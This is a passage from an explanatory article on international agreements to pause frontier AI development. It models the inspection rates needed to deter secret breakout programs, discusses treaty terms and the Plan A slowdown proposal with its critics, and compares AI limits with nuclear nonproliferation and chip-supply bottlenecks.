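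Shorter warning makes cheating harder to deter. If inspectors detect a secret program at an average rate of m per month, they catch it within w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Gan assigns each country a payoff of 3.2 for a successful breakout, 2.5 for cooperation and 1.0 for a race, which is also what a cheater gets if caught in time. Deterrence then requires:

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w, or about 0.38 / w

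Each country will pay for monitoring only up to its gain from cooperation, 1.5. If monitoring costs 27 × m, the highest affordable m is about 0.056. At that level, inspectors need at least 6.9 months to catch a cheater. After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower could catch up in less time than that, so the agreement ends. Halving the cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Cheating must be caught sooner when the rivals are more equal. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at the original cost.

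Gan presents these dates as illustrative, not as forecasts, and two features of the model limit what they imply for a real treaty. First, deterrence works by making cheating not worth the risk. At the minimum level of monitoring, a state that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. Second, the model treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive, even though the leader in the simulation still reaches the final milestone first once the pause ends. A breakout is therefore worthwhile only if the follower can exploit a temporary lead.

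A real agreement would also need terms for ending it. Finke surveyed major arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a fixed term, during which a new organization would work out when development could safely resume. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data center so far took to build. The other members would have that time to respond, much less than the year negotiators sought with Iran.

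### What proponents would do with the time

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out in *AI 2040*. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development when AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. Superintelligence arrives that year instead of in 2030. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that would give both countries time to become confident that their systems are safe.

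*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, argues that the number of years is a poor measure of a slowdown's value. It recommends that researchers use increasingly capable AI to help with safety work and study systems similar to the ones that will eventually be dangerous, and that developers use the time to adopt safer designs that need more compute, such as models whose reasoning people can read. The co-author's personal estimate of the chance of a great future is 95% with a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% with one that relies on crude compute caps, and 20% with none, so the argument depends heavily on using the time well.

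Gan's simulations add a reason for caution, because most of the benefit of a pause depends on what happens afterward. In the scenario, a race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A 24-month joint pause with continued safety research lowers this to 7% if the first country to reach the final milestone also ends the danger from its rival's program. If both programs run to completion, the chance of catastrophe is 79% even with the pause.

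Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for less in September 2026, calling for "an extra year or two". According to Gan, the main geopolitical objection to such proposals is that a government that restrains its own companies may lose the lead to a foreign rival. On Gan's illustrative numbers, the leader could stop alone for about 12 months before the follower caught up. One extra year would use up the whole lead, and a second would require the rival to pause too. A leader that slowed down without stopping could stay ahead for longer, but the follower's program would still be dangerous in itself.

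Another objection to Plan A is that it lets both countries keep adding chips, partly to make safer designs practical. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal collapsed, the larger stock would make the race faster. The extra chips make little difference if catastrophe is already 99% likely, but they could make things much worse if the risk is 10% and chip shortages would otherwise prevent a sudden acceleration.

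The plan would put new American data centers in Mongolia, near China, and new Chinese ones in Canada, near the United States. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its own exposed data centers rather than let the other seize them. Iran's quick recovery with its stored centrifuges shows why this matters. It also shows why the plan would be hard to negotiate, because both powers would want to keep their chips at home as insurance, as Iran kept its centrifuges.

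The AI Futures Project estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. At a constant rate, that is nearly 7% a year, or 29% over five years. The co-author estimates a roughly 20% risk that a secret project overtakes the deal's members or comes close enough to force them to respond. If these estimates are right, planning for the deal's collapse deserves at least as much attention as catching cheaters.

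### Testing the nuclear comparison

Safeguards inspectors can measure progress toward 25 kg of U-235, but AI has no accepted equivalent. MAIM's main red line is autonomous research, MIRI's treaty counts training operations, and *AI breakout time* adds biological attacks, so a state could be years from one of these thresholds and already past another. The compute needed for a given AI capability also falls over time, while the work needed to enrich a bomb's worth of uranium stays constant. Breakout time can still help negotiators compare how long a dash would take with the time they need to detect it, decide and respond, but they would have to recalculate it constantly.

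Several of the lasting nuclear delays, such as those in Libya and Taiwan, left a state without material or equipment it needed. Nobody can remove a trained model from a country with the same confidence, because a single hidden copy would preserve it. Even if every copy of the leading models disappeared, developers could start again from the best models already available for download. Removing chips is a more practical way to cause delay, because officials can count and destroy them. Chip supply also has narrower bottlenecks than centrifuge supply. According to *AI breakout time*, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each.

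**Monitoring.** *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that inspectors could verify limits on AI in data centers within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Inspectors would need special hardware in the data centers and a jointly trusted facility that could check results without exposing secrets. Rodriguez and Cox report a claim from Plan A that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that countries could declare. The other 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate is still 200,000, or 20 times the hidden stock in the worked example. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that many methods would struggle against years of open subversion, for instance if a state built its own unmonitored chips. As with Iran's nuclear program, inspectors would be easiest to lose after an attack, when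 outsiders would need them most.

The United States already had nuclear weapons when it tried to stop others from getting them, so a delay mostly preserved the existing balance. In AI, American companies keep advancing while the US government slows China, so a successful delay widens the American lead, and China has reason to see it as part of a bid for dominance. Mutual limits reduce this problem because both sides stop. US–Soviet arms control, in which two armed rivals limited their own forces, is a closer precedent for such limits than the campaign to keep Iran from a first bomb.

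Nuclear programs usually answered to one government, and outsiders could press a leader such as Park or Gaddafi. Private AI companies have their own investors, customers and plans. MIRI suggests that a government may let them race ahead because it fears that interfering would ruin the country's chance of winning. Threatening that government works only if it is able and willing to control the companies. Waiting for a rival to lose interest helped in Libya, but it is a poor strategy when each better model can bring in more revenue.

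But if safety research succeeds, extra years could make a later AI system less dangerous to everyone, including the country that builds it, whereas they did not make an eventual North Korean bomb any less dangerous to its neighbors. Rivals in AI therefore have a stronger shared interest in delay than the United States and North Korea did, provided they believe the danger is real and do the research before the limits lapse.
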